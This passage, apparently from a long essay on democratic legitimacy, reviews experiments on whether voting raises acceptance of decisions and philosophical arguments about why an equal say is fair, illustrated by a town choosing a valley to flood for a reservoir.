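None of this requires anyone to think the vote was fair, and it works much better for political parties than for the farmers. A party can win back power in four years, but the upper valley will still be under the reservoir after the next election. If the farmers accept the decision, they need some other reason.

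### A fair hearing

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged mock legal disputes to find out which procedures people preferred. In some, each side's lawyer gathered and presented the evidence, as in an American trial. In others, an investigator working for the judge did this. People tended to rate the first kind of trial as fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people want to control what the judge hears because they think it gives them a better chance of a just result.

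Later experiments showed that people value having a say for reasons besides control over the decision. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students do a task for which an experimenter set a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some could give it only after the decision was final, and some had no chance to speak. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler concluded that a hearing matters partly because it shows people that the group respects them.

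Tyler applied the idea to government in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and their sense of legitimacy depended more on whether officers and judges had treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted. Researchers in this tradition usually look at whether a procedure lets people voice their opinions, and whether officials apply the rules without bias and treat people with dignity.

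Psychologists call this body of work procedural fairness theory. If people feel better about a decision after a hearing that could not affect it, a mayor for life could choose the valley first and hold the hearing afterwards to win people over. The psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them open to exploitation.

The theory also had less support than its reputation suggested, at least for government policy. Much of the research asked people how fair a procedure had seemed and then whether they accepted the decision. The two answers are correlated, but someone who likes a decision may call the procedure fair for that reason. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 500 journal articles on the theory and found only 52 that had changed the procedure in an experiment. Only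 three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision. Most of the research also concerned one person's dealings with an official or a manager, which is rather different from a town's choice of a valley.

### A fine that the players chose

Outside the laboratory, people seem more likely to follow rules they made themselves. Pranab Bardhan found that farmers were less likely to break irrigation rules that they had written, and Bruno Frey found less tax evasion in the Swiss cantons where citizens took more part in government. But selection could explain both findings. Cantons that give citizens more votes may have had more trusting and law-abiding citizens to begin with, and farmers who can agree on rules would probably have obeyed any sensible rule.

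Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way around this problem. They divided 276 Brown University students into groups of four. In each round, a computer paired up the members of each group, and each player chose to cooperate or defect, options labeled only 1 and 2 on the screen. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, then played ten more rounds. The table shows how many points a player earned, with 50 points worth a dollar.

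| Player's own choice | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 40 points each instead of 50. The fine takes 12 points from a player who defects against a cooperator, which makes cooperating the better reply to cooperation, by 2 points. Defecting is still the better reply to defection, by 30 points. If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, a player should cooperate when 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. So the fine works only if players trust each other to respond to it by cooperating.

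In the first ten rounds, cooperation fell from 32 per cent to 7 per cent. Only 53 per cent of the players then voted for the fine. After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it counted them, the majority decided whether to impose the fine, and the computer broke ties. If it did not, the computer chose at random. The players learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it.

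Simply comparing groups that chose the fine with groups that had it imposed on them would be misleading. Of the players in groups that chose it, 76 per cent had voted for it, against 52 per cent in the groups where the computer imposed it, and people who vote for a fine on defectors may be more cooperative anyway. Dal Bó and his co-authors therefore compared only people who had voted the same way. Whether the computer counted a group's votes was a matter of chance, so the people who voted for the fine and got it by vote were, on average, the same sort of people as those who voted for it and got it from the computer. These were their rates of cooperation in the first round after the vote, before anyone had seen how the others would behave under the fine:

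| | Group voted in the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

After adjustment for the mix of voters, the fine raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points when the group had voted it in, roughly 40 per cent more than the rise of about 35 points when the computer imposed it.

Another possible explanation is that winning a vote reveals that other members of the group want to cooperate. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 new students, in which the computer told players whether at least two people in their group had voted for the fine. Among players who had voted for the fine, had it imposed on them and knew that at least two people wanted it, 62.5 per cent cooperated, still well below 82 per cent. The researchers estimated that this information accounts for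 only about a fifth of the effect of voting. The effect was also concentrated among students with lower scores on the mathematics section of the American college admissions test, who should have been less likely to draw such inferences from the result.

The experiment is less encouraging about losers' consent. At first, voting made no difference to cooperation among people who had voted against the fine. They cooperated more in a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners. The people who responded to the vote were those who had already wanted the fine, like the supporters of the dam in the reservoir town. The samples are also small. Among groups that had split two against two, cooperation was 52 per cent where the vote decided and 44 per cent where the computer did, a gap that could be chance. The researchers say it is unclear whether their results apply to a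 whole country.

### A dividend that does not always appear

*Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) reviews economists' experiments on this question. The dividend is the extra cooperation that a rule produces when people choose it by vote. Many of the experiments use a public goods game, in which each player can pay money into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. The group does best if everyone pays in, but each player does best by paying nothing and still taking a share. In Switzerland, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld found that a fine too small to deter a selfish player raised contributions much more when the players had voted for it.

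About two dozen of the papers in the review found a dividend, but sixteen found mixed results, no effect or a negative one. Markussen and Tyran report that Carlo Gallier found that voting made people who supported a rule contribute more and those who were outvoted contribute less, so the effects cancelled out. When Björn Vollan and colleagues repeated the Swiss experiment in China, players cooperated more when the experimenter imposed the rule. Markussen and Tyran conclude that the dividend is not an established fact about cooperation games. The review appeared in 2025, with the same conclusion, as *A Dividend of Democracy*, a chapter of the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Public Choice*.

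Markussen and Tyran propose three ways a vote could raise cooperation. The first is selection, where cooperative groups are the ones that vote for cooperative rules. The second is signalling, where people who see that others voted for a rule expect them to keep it and so keep it too. The third is motivation, where people feel more bound by a rule because they helped choose it. Only motivation is quite what Tocqueville had in mind. A ruler could get the benefit of signalling by publishing an honest opinion poll, and selection would not make anybody more cooperative.

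Signalling probably weakens as groups grow, because one vote among millions reveals little about a neighbour. Thomas Jensen and Thomas Markussen found a much larger dividend in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, and researchers have hardly tested larger groups. Markussen and Tyran suggest that motivation is stronger in cultures that emphasise equal rights and participation, which would explain the difference between Switzerland and China. But researchers have found positive effects in Uganda and Egypt and none in Liberia, and still know little about which features of a culture matter.

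Citizens of large states mostly vote for people rather than rules. Markussen and Tyran list Schories (2022) among the studies that found a benefit from electing a decision-maker. That experiment, with 280 people at Hamburg University, used the Brown design but gave each group a leader who chose whether to change the payoffs. Some groups elected their leader and others got one by lottery. Players always learned their leader's choice, even when the computer overrode it, so they had the same information either way. After adjustment for selection and for the change in payoffs, an elected leader's choice increased cooperation by 47 percentage points. The estimate for a leader picked by lottery was 19 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

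The elected leaders were no more cooperative than other players, so the difference seems to lie in how people responded to them. Unlike in Brown, people who had not wanted the change responded most strongly. This is the best laboratory evidence that an election can win over people who disagree, but the headline figure of 47 points overstates the effect. Much of it comes from groups whose elected leader rejected the change, where cooperation fell to about a quarter of players. In the first round after the change, cooperation was only about 17 points higher when an elected leader had made the change than when the computer had.

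### Indonesian villages and Swedish classrooms

Benjamin Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, tested a vote on projects proposed for the voters' own villages. Under an Indonesian government programme supported by a World Bank loan, each village proposed one project for the whole village and another that only women chose. Most of the projects were roads, bridges, irrigation or clean water. In villages of about 2,200 people, an average of about 48 attended the meetings where projects were normally chosen, and most of them were local officials and neighbourhood heads. In 2005 and 2006, Olken randomly assigned some of 49 villages to hold a plebiscite instead, in which every adult could vote. Turnout was 79 per cent, so about twenty times as many people took part as at the meetings.

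The plebiscites hardly changed what villages chose for their general project. Roads and bridges made up 59 per cent of the choices in villages that voted and 61 per cent in villages that held meetings. Yet villagers were much happier with the results when they had voted. The share who said that the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in villages that voted, and the share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher. The share who said they would contribute labour to the project rose from 70 to 84 per cent. Voting did not change villagers' opinions of the village head or the president, so their greater satisfaction with the project did not simply reflect a better view of government in general.

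The vote put projects in somewhat better places, but this seems to explain only part of the increase in villagers' satisfaction. Most of the increase remained after Olken allowed for the type of project, whether it was in the villager's own hamlet and whether it was the one they had most wanted. Only women could vote on the women's project, and satisfaction with it rose only among women, which also suggests that having a vote mattered.

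Some villagers promised to work on the projects, but Olken did not follow the villages long enough to see who did. He also cannot rule out private deals. One village head persuaded the people of one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. The effects were strongest in poorer villages, and on some measures they vanished in the richest. A similar experiment in Afghanistan also found that villagers were more satisfied after a vote.

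The Swedish experiments point the other way. Esaiasson and colleagues thought earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the most obvious reason people accept a decision, which is that they agree with it. They ran 27 experiments, mostly with high school students, that varied both how a decision was made and whether participants got the outcome they wanted. In 18, participants read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290, which was either donated to Doctors Without Borders or kept for a party. Depending on the experiment, the decision came from a direct vote, elected representatives or experts, or from fairer and less fair versions of the same procedure.

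Their model has four causal paths. In path A, the actual procedure affects how fair people think it was, and in path B, that judgement affects their willingness to accept the decision. These two paths make up the standard theory. In path C, getting the outcome they wanted leads people to think the procedure was fair, and in path D, the outcome affects acceptance directly.

In the first experiment, 312 adults, whom the researchers recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station, read that either a local referendum or expert officials had decided on the ban. Every scale ran from 0 to 1. These are the estimated strengths of the paths:

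| Path | Effect |
|---|---|
| A: referendum instead of experts → seems fairer | 0.285 |
| B: seems fairer → more acceptance | 0.378 |
| C: wanted outcome → seems fairer | 0.196 |
| D: wanted outcome → more acceptance | 0.323 |

The total effect of the referendum is A times B, or 0.108, plus a small direct effect of −0.011, which makes 0.097. The total effect of the outcome is C times B, or 0.074, plus D, which makes 0.397. So holding a referendum raised acceptance by about a tenth of the scale, and giving people the decision they wanted raised it by about four-tenths.

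Across the 27 experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues estimated that the outcome affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did, and in many of them the gap was wider. The outcome had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in all 27, and the procedure had one in only seven. They then asked a national sample of 1,001 Swedes about a ban on begging, a live political dispute at the time. Making the decision by referendum instead of in the local council raised acceptance by 0.024, which was indistinguishable from zero, while getting the preferred decision raised it by 0.416.

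### How far the findings agree

The two sets of results are more similar than they look. Olken's scales also ran from 0 to 1 (apart from a few yes-or-no questions), and a plebiscite raised most answers by 0.05 to 0.13, about as much as the referendum raised acceptance at the Gothenburg station. Olken calls changes of this size dramatic, while Esaiasson's team considers them small, partly because it compares them with the effect of winning.

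The effect of winning, however, does differ. In Indonesia, having the project built in their own hamlet raised villagers' answers on whether it matched their wishes by about 0.10, not much more than the 0.06 gain from the vote. This is probably because nobody in the villages lost very much, since the money came from outside and a hamlet that missed out could hope for a project the following year. A Swede who thinks that a girl should be free to wear a veil at school loses more when the town forbids it. If this is right, a fair procedure will increase acceptance most when the stakes are modest and least in disputes like the one over the upper valley, where the town most needs people to accept the decision.

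The procedures also differed more in Indonesia. Olken's villagers went from a meeting full of officials to a ballot for everyone. The Swedes compared referendums, elected councils and professional administrators, all within a system that people can change by voting. Nobody asked them to accept a decree from a ruler they could not remove, so their answers are weak evidence about how much less readily they would accept decisions if Sweden abolished elections. Esaiasson's team adds that fair procedures may build trust in government over many years even if they do little for any single decision.

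The experiments give conflicting results about losers, and nobody has yet reconciled them. At Brown, voting at first had no effect on opponents of the fine. It apparently made Gallier's outvoted players less cooperative, while in Hamburg the opponents responded most. The Swedish team found no sign that the procedure mattered more to losers than to winners.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 Americans voted on three policies, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and were always told that the decision had gone against them. Some had first explored a display where they could hear recordings of other participants explaining their experiences. In questionnaires, the people who had used the display scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on understanding the decision and 0.71 higher on trusting it. They scored only 0.34 higher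 on willingness to abide by it and 0.29 higher on feeling heard, and chance could explain either of those differences. An interview with an AI program about their own views made people feel more heard but did not clearly make them more willing to comply. As in Sweden, it was easier to improve people's opinion of the process than to make them more willing to accept the decision.

### Buy-in under autocracy

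If results matter more than procedures, an autocracy that delivers what people want should be able to win their consent. Surveys suggest that some do. In face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people in China, analysed by researchers from Harvard's Ash Center, satisfaction with the central government rose from 86 per cent in 2003 to 93 per cent in 2016. Few elected governments come near such figures. Incomes grew enormously in those years, so many people had good reason to be pleased.

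Autocrats can also offer people a hearing without giving them a vote. Sunstein describes a lunch in a country that was not a democracy, where he told officials that voters can demand new leaders when things go badly. One official replied that the government regularly consulted the public and changed its policies if people were hurting. This reply deserves to be taken seriously, because the experiments on voice found that people value a hearing even when they cannot control the result. But officials in such a system can stop listening whenever they like, and the people they consult cannot remove them.

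People may be afraid to answer the surveys honestly. Researchers test for this with a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. They randomly split a sample in two. One half sees, say, three harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same three and a sensitive one, such as "I support the president." If the first half agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, about 70 per cent of people must support the president.

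In early 2015 Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used list experiments in Russia to estimate support for Vladimir Putin. Their estimate of about 80 per cent was within ten points of what people said when asked directly, and they concluded that his popularity was mostly real. In China, by contrast, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90 per cent of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent in list experiments. About 40 per cent appeared to stay away from protests because they feared repression.

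List experiments also have problems. People may count carelessly when a list gets longer, which lowers the estimate, and someone who agrees with every statement or none reveals their answer. When Frye's team repeated their work in 2020 and 2021, they got lower estimates of support for Putin but warned that the method might be responsible. Even an honest answer doesn't show that support would survive a free press. The original survey took place a year after the seizure of Crimea, which state television had celebrated with little contradiction.

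Even so, support of 50 to 70 per cent would be a good result for most elected governments. The bigger difference is that in a democracy, people who do not support the government say so, and the rulers can see how many of them there are. The economist Timur Kuran argued that under a repressive government, each person who hides an opinion makes the others think they are alone, so neither the ruler nor the opponents know how weak the support is. In November 1989 the Romanian Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as its leader. On 21 December part of a crowd that officials had assembled to applaud him began to jeer, and he was executed four days later.

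## What makes a way of deciding fair to the people bound by it?

Someone can accept a decision and still object to how others made it. The shopkeeper in the reservoir town got the valley they wanted and complains only that six families chose it. Most philosophical explanations of why this could be a real grievance rely on the value of an equal say.

Three cases are difficult for these explanations. The town could choose between the valleys by tossing a coin, which treats everyone equally but gives no one a say. It could have a kind mayor for life who gives everybody's interests the same weight. And nearly every real democracy leaves most decisions to elected officials, who have far more power than the people who elect them. A good account of fairness should explain what is missing from the coin toss and the mayor without implying that every parliament is unfair.

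### Ruling ourselves

One explanation starts from liberty. Each person ought to be in charge of their own life, but laws and customs shape it too, and nobody can control those alone. The philosopher Carol Gould concluded that people govern themselves only if each has an equal voice in the decisions that shape their surroundings. A self-governing group would then have some right to decide badly, just as an adult has some right to make a bad marriage. Neither the coin nor the kind mayor would be fair on this view, because neither gives the townspeople any control.

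The 1,300 people who voted against the upper valley still have to live with a reservoir that others imposed on them. In 1970 Robert Paul Wolff concluded that if free people live only under rules they have accepted, every decision has to be unanimous. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we have political procedures largely because people disagree. Requiring unanimity would also favour whoever likes things as they are, since one farmer could stop the dam.

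Jean-Jacques Rousseau hoped to avoid this problem by arguing that a law expresses a general will when everyone has a voice in making it and it applies to everyone alike, so people who obey it are not obeying any particular person. Anna Stilz has defended a modern version of this argument, but a farmer could answer that 1,900 neighbours can overrule someone as completely as one mayor can.

Other philosophers say the right of self-government belongs to the town as a whole. That avoids Wolff's problem, but a people might use this right to set up a monarchy, as John Locke thought a majority could. The right would protect the town from conquest by its neighbours without requiring it to hold votes. The remaining part of the argument from liberty is that if nobody can have full control over a shared decision, nobody should have more control than anyone else, which is a claim about equality and needs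 its own defence.

### An even compromise

Peter Singer offered one answer in 1973. People who share a town have to settle some things together, and they disagree about how. Anyone who insists on their own way is in effect claiming to be dictator on that question, and these claims cannot all succeed. He argued that an equal vote is a fair compromise because everyone gives up the same amount, on the condition that the others do too. Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that voting respects people's opinions by giving each the same weight.

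The kind mayor fails this test, because one person's claim to dictate overrides everyone else's. The coin is harder to dismiss, because people who agree to toss it also give up their claims to dictate, and they all do so equally.

Waldron's point about opinions helps distinguish voting from tossing a coin, since a coin is no more likely to land on the upper valley if 1,900 people want it than if 19 do. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind so that a single voter can break a tie. A coin toss meets the first two conditions but not the third.

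Majority rule also gives people what they want more often than a coin toss does. Suppose there are three voters, each as likely to favour one option as the other. A coin toss gives each of them their way half the time, while a majority vote does so three-quarters of the time, because a voter loses only when both of the others disagree. The advantage shrinks quickly as numbers grow, and by the same reasoning one of 3,200 voters gets their way only about 50.7 per cent of the time. Even so, the town's vote on the reservoir pleased 1,900 people, when a coin toss would have pleased 1,600 on average.

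A better rival to majority rule is to let everyone vote and then draw one ballot at random. This would have given the upper valley a 59 per cent chance of winning. Every vote counts equally and raises its side's chances, and the smaller side sometimes wins. The philosopher Ben Saunders has defended lotteries of this kind, and they are compatible with Singer's idea of an even compromise. The obvious objection, that the town would sometimes adopt a plan almost nobody wanted, is an objection to the results. Estlund argues more generally that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would be good enough, so democrats must also believe that voting makes better decisions than chance.

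Singer's argument also assumes that people agree on the compromise. If they disagree about whether to vote at all, a vote on that question will not satisfy those who object to voting. Landa and Pevnick, in *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?*, note that such disagreements are common. Supporters of lotteries think that elections favour the rich and famous, and supporters of rule by officials chosen by examination think that elections give power to the incompetent. A town that adopts elections overrules both groups, so its defenders need a reason other than agreement for saying that an equal vote is fair.

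### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano gives such a reason. His argument has four premises.

1. Everyone's interests matter equally, so people should have equal opportunities to advance them.
2. People have a fallible and biased understanding of their own interests and of other people's.
3. People have a basic interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals.
4. They disagree deeply about how to arrange the life they share.

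Christiano concludes that people must have an equal say, because only then can they see that they are treated as equals, even though they disagree.

This explains what is wrong with rule by even a very kind mayor. Suppose the mayor gave the farmers' interests full weight and still chose the upper valley. The farmers can see the water rising, but they have only the mayor's word that their interests got full weight, and the mayor is as fallible and biased as anyone else. If the decision were made by vote, they could check the count.

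A coin toss is just as easy to check, so Christiano needs the first two premises to exclude it. People want a say partly to correct others' mistakes about what is good for them, and a coin toss gives them no chance to do that.

On Christiano's view, a farmer who defies the vote claims a better right than the neighbours to decide about what they all share, and so treats them as inferiors. A democratic decision therefore creates a duty to obey. The duty has limits, because a majority that took away the farmers' right to vote would destroy the equality that gave its decisions authority. A group that loses every vote may have a similar complaint.

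Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, doubts that denying people a vote insults them. Excluding people need not imply that their interests matter less. Defenders of colonial rule, for example, claimed to serve the interests of the people they ruled. Excluding people may imply that they would vote for unjust laws, but that is not obviously an insult if the judgement is justified.

In *The labors of justice*, Howard accepts these objections but locates the insult in being shut out of a shared duty. Everyone has a duty to help build and maintain a just society, and much of that work consists of making laws. People who exclude someone from lawmaking therefore treat a shared responsibility as none of that person's business. On this view, the kind mayor does wrong by taking over work that belongs to everyone, even if the mayor does it well.

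If, as Howard holds, the purpose of a say is to get justice done, citizens have reason to hand a decision to whoever will do that better, as legislatures let central banks set interest rates. Howard accepts this and treats democracy as a default that citizens may depart from. But they should keep the power to take decisions back, because anyone they trust may turn out to be wrong. This is sensible advice, but it makes the case against a permanently wise mayor depend on no such mayor existing.

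### No one above anyone else

Kolodny's own argument is about rank. He asks readers to imagine a class of ascetic warriors who rule with perfect justice, give everyone their due and gain nothing for themselves. Nobody has too little, yet the warriors seem to stand above everyone else. His argument can be put like this:

1. People have a strong interest in not standing below others in a social hierarchy.
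2. Being subject to someone's greater power puts a person below them, at least when the person cannot avoid that power, nobody can overrule it and force stands behind it.
3. Political power is like this.
4. So if people are to live as equals, they need equal opportunities to influence political decisions, and only democracy provides them.

A manager also has power over an employee, but the employee can resign, and the law limits what the manager may demand. Kolodny writes that control over the use of force is special because it is "the power that usually determines the distribution of other powers". The people who control force can decide what managers may do and who owns the valley.

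Daniel Viehoff bases a duty to obey on a similar idea. Neighbours need common rules, and if the strongest can impose the rules, the others live in subjection. By following the result of an equal vote, the neighbours can agree on rules without letting anyone's greater power decide them.

The kind mayor is in the same position as the warriors. But the coin passes Kolodny's test, because it puts nobody above anybody. His argument explains well what is wrong with the six families, but it gives the town no reason to prefer voting to tossing a coin.

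In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that many familiar objections, including those to corruption, discrimination and the power of the state, are at bottom objections to being someone's inferior. He also says that a difference in power is less objectionable if officials hold their powers for impersonal reasons, if they have no more discretion than those reasons justify, and if the people subject to them have equal influence over how they use that discretion.

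Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, admires Kolodny's book but objects that it bases people's claims to a better life on interests they plainly have, such as flourishing, and offers no comparable basis for the claim against inferiority. Someone might therefore object to hierarchies only because they tend to oppress people and damage their self-respect, which would make the argument instrumental. Sharp also notes that Kolodny now leaves open whether democracy is necessary, since the other safeguards might be enough without it. This concession weakens Kolodny's argument, which no longer shows that a society of equals must be a democracy. Sharp wants egalitarians to consider other ways of reducing hierarchy too, such as rotating offices, choosing some officials by lot, dividing powers more widely and making it easier to emigrate.

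Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, goes further and denies that unequal power is in itself a form of inferiority. Cox imagines a society of equals who vote by machine, and a second society that is identical except that a fault makes its machines double-count the votes of everyone whose name begins with a letter from N to Z. The fault never changes a result, and nobody knows about it. Half the people have more power than the other half, but nobody defers to anyone, and Cox sees no loss of social equality.

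Kolodny could answer that the favoured voters do not know about their power and might refuse to use it if they did. So Cox adds a programmer who secretly tells each of them. They go on using their double votes, but will lose them if they tell anyone, and still nobody defers to them. In a final variation, everyone believes that some people's votes count double and treats those people as superiors, although the programmer has secretly made all the votes equal. Cox thinks that making the votes really unequal would do no further harm, because the harm comes from the deference that people can extract when others believe they are powerful. If Cox is right, democracy helps people to live as equals but is not itself part of their equality.

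These cases depend on secrets, but constitutions are usually public. Everyone in the town knows about the six families, and everyone would have known who held Mill's extra votes. Cox therefore has nearly as much reason as Kolodny to object to both arrangements, though because of their effects. The case of the faulty machines also suggests that fairness involves more than rank. A person who discovered that their vote had counted for half as much as a neighbour's would feel cheated, with good reason, even if nobody had looked down on them. Singer's idea of an even compromise explains that complaint better than Kolodny's idea of hierarchy.

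### The power of elected officials

Representative government seems to create the inequality that these arguments condemn. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, measures power by how much a person's choice can change the probability of an outcome. If three people vote on a proposal and two of them are each as likely to vote for it as against it, the third can raise the chance of approval from a quarter to three-quarters, and so has a power of a half. By this measure, each member of an elected council of seven has a power of about 31 per cent over the choice of valley. One of 3,200 voters has a power of about 1.4 per cent over which of two candidates wins a seat, and far less over the choice of valley.

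Ronald Dworkin concluded that equal political power is not a coherent aim. Equalising power between officials and citizens would mean "destroying representative government altogether". Even without officials, energetic and persuasive citizens would have more influence than others. Landa and Pevnick add that a state committed to equal influence would have to worry about a gifted speaker with a large audience, or someone who used their savings to start a socialist magazine. Dworkin later retreated from the view that only results can justify a system, but his objection to equal power still stands.

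The part about persuasion is easier to answer. Kolodny asks only that people have equal opportunities for informed and autonomous influence. Someone persuaded by a good speech still has a vote and uses it according to their own judgement.

Kolodny's reply about officials was that citizens delegate power to representatives as clients do to lawyers, and that hiring a lawyer doesn't make anyone the lawyer's inferior. But a client can instruct a lawyer and dismiss them at any time, while voters usually have to wait years and cannot legally hold politicians to their promises. Ingham compares voters to a slave whose owner dies and leaves a will allowing the slave to choose the next owner from a list, which does not make the slave the new owner's equal.

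Viehoff suggested in 2019 that unequal power creates a hierarchy only if people cannot reasonably see how to justify it in a way that respects everyone's equal moral importance. The power of elected officials would pass this test. Ingham objects that epistocracy might pass it too, since Brennan's case for it does not assume that some people matter less than others.

Ingham responds that equality requires equal *arbitrary* power. Power is arbitrary unless the constraints on it lead everyone to expect its holder to act the same way whatever the holder's tastes, values and interests. In Ingham's example, the manager of a workers' cooperative alone decides on promotions, but the criteria are clear, and a manager who departs from them is sure to lose the job and their membership. The workers therefore have no reason to flatter the manager. If the penalty were small and the reviewers careless,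 workers could gain by laughing at the manager's jokes. On Ingham's account, high status consists partly in everyone knowing that they can gain by pleasing you, and power creates that incentive when it is arbitrary but not when it is adequately constrained.

The distinction also applies where power is formally equal. Suppose racist thugs promise to beat up a man if he votes, although officials would count his ballot like any other. His vote could affect the result as much as anyone's, but political parties can safely ignore him because they expect him to stay at home. Ingham sees a milder version of this in Texas, where voters could use gun permits as ID, which white people were more likely to have, but not social service cards, which black and Latino people were more likely to have.

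Citizens in a democracy have arbitrary power, because they may vote for any reason they like, but ideally they have equal amounts of it and officials have none. Unequal power also explains what is wrong with the kind mayor. Even if a lord treats a servant as a friend, the servant still has every reason to keep the lord happy. Brennan compares unequal voting rights to a raised middle finger, which is insulting only where people have adopted that convention. Ingham replies that people have an incentive to please the powerful whatever their power symbolises.

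But real officials, unlike the manager of the cooperative, make hundreds of decisions between elections, and voters know little about most of them. Ingham concedes this, and also that constraints can work without elections, as when judges who serve for life decide carefully to protect their reputations. Ingham only conjectures that democracies constrain their leaders better than a system that promotes officials by examination, where the people at the top answer to nobody.

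Landa and Pevnick compare representative democracy with an idealised version of Singapore or China because they think the usual comparison, with hereditary monarchy and oligarchy, is too easy. They agree that equality favours democracy over those two, but they see no clear advantage over the idealised system. Anyone there could sit the examinations as often as they liked and rise by doing well in office. Both systems give great power to a few people and offer everyone a formally equal chance of gaining it. Equal votes are a real difference, but Landa and Pevnick think it is a small one when rich and well-organised groups have so much influence over which candidates stand and what voters believe.

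Like Popper, they value elections as a peaceful way to remove bad leaders. But many kinds of elected government allow that, including one that gives some people extra votes, as Mill proposed. They therefore give equality a different role, as a reason to choose the kind that gives each person one vote and a fair chance of office.

Landa and Pevnick probably underrate the vote. Voters who will never hold office still help decide who keeps it, whereas people who fail the examination have no power over those who pass. How much the vote constrains officials is a factual question, though, so anyone who relies on Ingham's answer needs evidence about how institutions work as well as a theory of equality.

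### Does anyone have a claim to power over others?

Arneson holds that only the rights or interests of the people under a power can justify it, and this applies to voters as well as to rulers. The shopkeeper's vote, unlike the freedom to choose a religion, is a small share in the power to flood eleven farms, so nobody is entitled to it just because they want it.

This is a strong objection to treating the vote as a personal liberty. It has less force against Kolodny, whose townspeople object to their neighbours having more power over them, rather than claiming power over their neighbours. If the town had no shared decisions to make, nobody would have a claim to any power.

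Christiano can even accept that power must serve the people subject to it, because he thinks one of their interests is in seeing that others treat them as equals. An equal say serves that interest directly. Arneson could then fairly ask how much this interest weighs against clean water or a lower death rate. Christiano's argument does not answer that question, but by asking it Arneson would be accepting that equality matters.

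Steven Wall (2007) argued by elimination. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, this strategy takes the values most often cited in democracy's favour, apart from its results, and tries to show that none of them justifies it. If they all fail, only results are left. Such an argument cannot rule out a value that nobody has thought of yet, and both Howard's shared duty and Ingham's equal arbitrary power were proposed later. But Wall's suspicion has held up well. Cox reached a similar conclusion about social equality, and Kolodny himself is now less sure that a society of equals must be a democracy.

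### Can any voting rule be fair?

William Riker had a more technical reason for doubting that voting is fair in itself. It comes from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, about rules that turn individual voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the whole group. Arrow asked for a rule that would meet these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the voters have.
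- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if the group prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's preference between X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two, whatever they think of Z.
- No one voter's ranking always becomes the group's.

Each condition seems reasonable, and Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of them.

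Majority voting shows how the trouble arises. Suppose 3,000 townspeople divide into three equal groups, which rank the three valleys like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Upper | Middle | Lower |
| B | Middle | Lower | Upper |
| C | Lower | Upper | Middle |

Groups A and C prefer the upper valley to the middle one, so the upper valley beats it by 2,000 votes to 1,000. The middle valley beats the lower one by the same margin, and the lower valley beats the upper one. If the town votes on two valleys and then puts the winner against the third, the valley left out of the first vote always wins. The person who decides the order of the votes can therefore choose the valley.

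Riker inferred that the will of the people often does not exist, and that clever tactics may decide the outcome of a vote. If so, democrats cannot defend voting as fair in itself. Riker still supported elections, for instrumental reasons.

A fair procedure can have more than one possible result, as a coin toss does. When voters' preferences form a circle, the voters have no single collective wish, but this does not show that the procedure treated any of them as less than equal.

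The theorem is not an argument for oligarchy either, because the six families would face the same problem whenever they disagreed about three valleys. A dictator avoids the problem, but only by violating the theorem's condition that there be no dictator.

Arrow's conditions also exclude how strongly people feel, which most people would consider relevant to fairness. In a 2019 book, Ingham proposed that people have political equality when any two groups that are the same size and care equally strongly have the same control over a decision. The process can still be fair when majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), if the groups with the most at stake tend to prevail.

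Political scientists disagree about how common these circles are. If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three options would have one about 9 per cent of the time. Real opinions are not random. Gerry Mackie has argued that they rarely form circles, while Riker and Ingham expect circles to be more common. With only two options, circles cannot happen.

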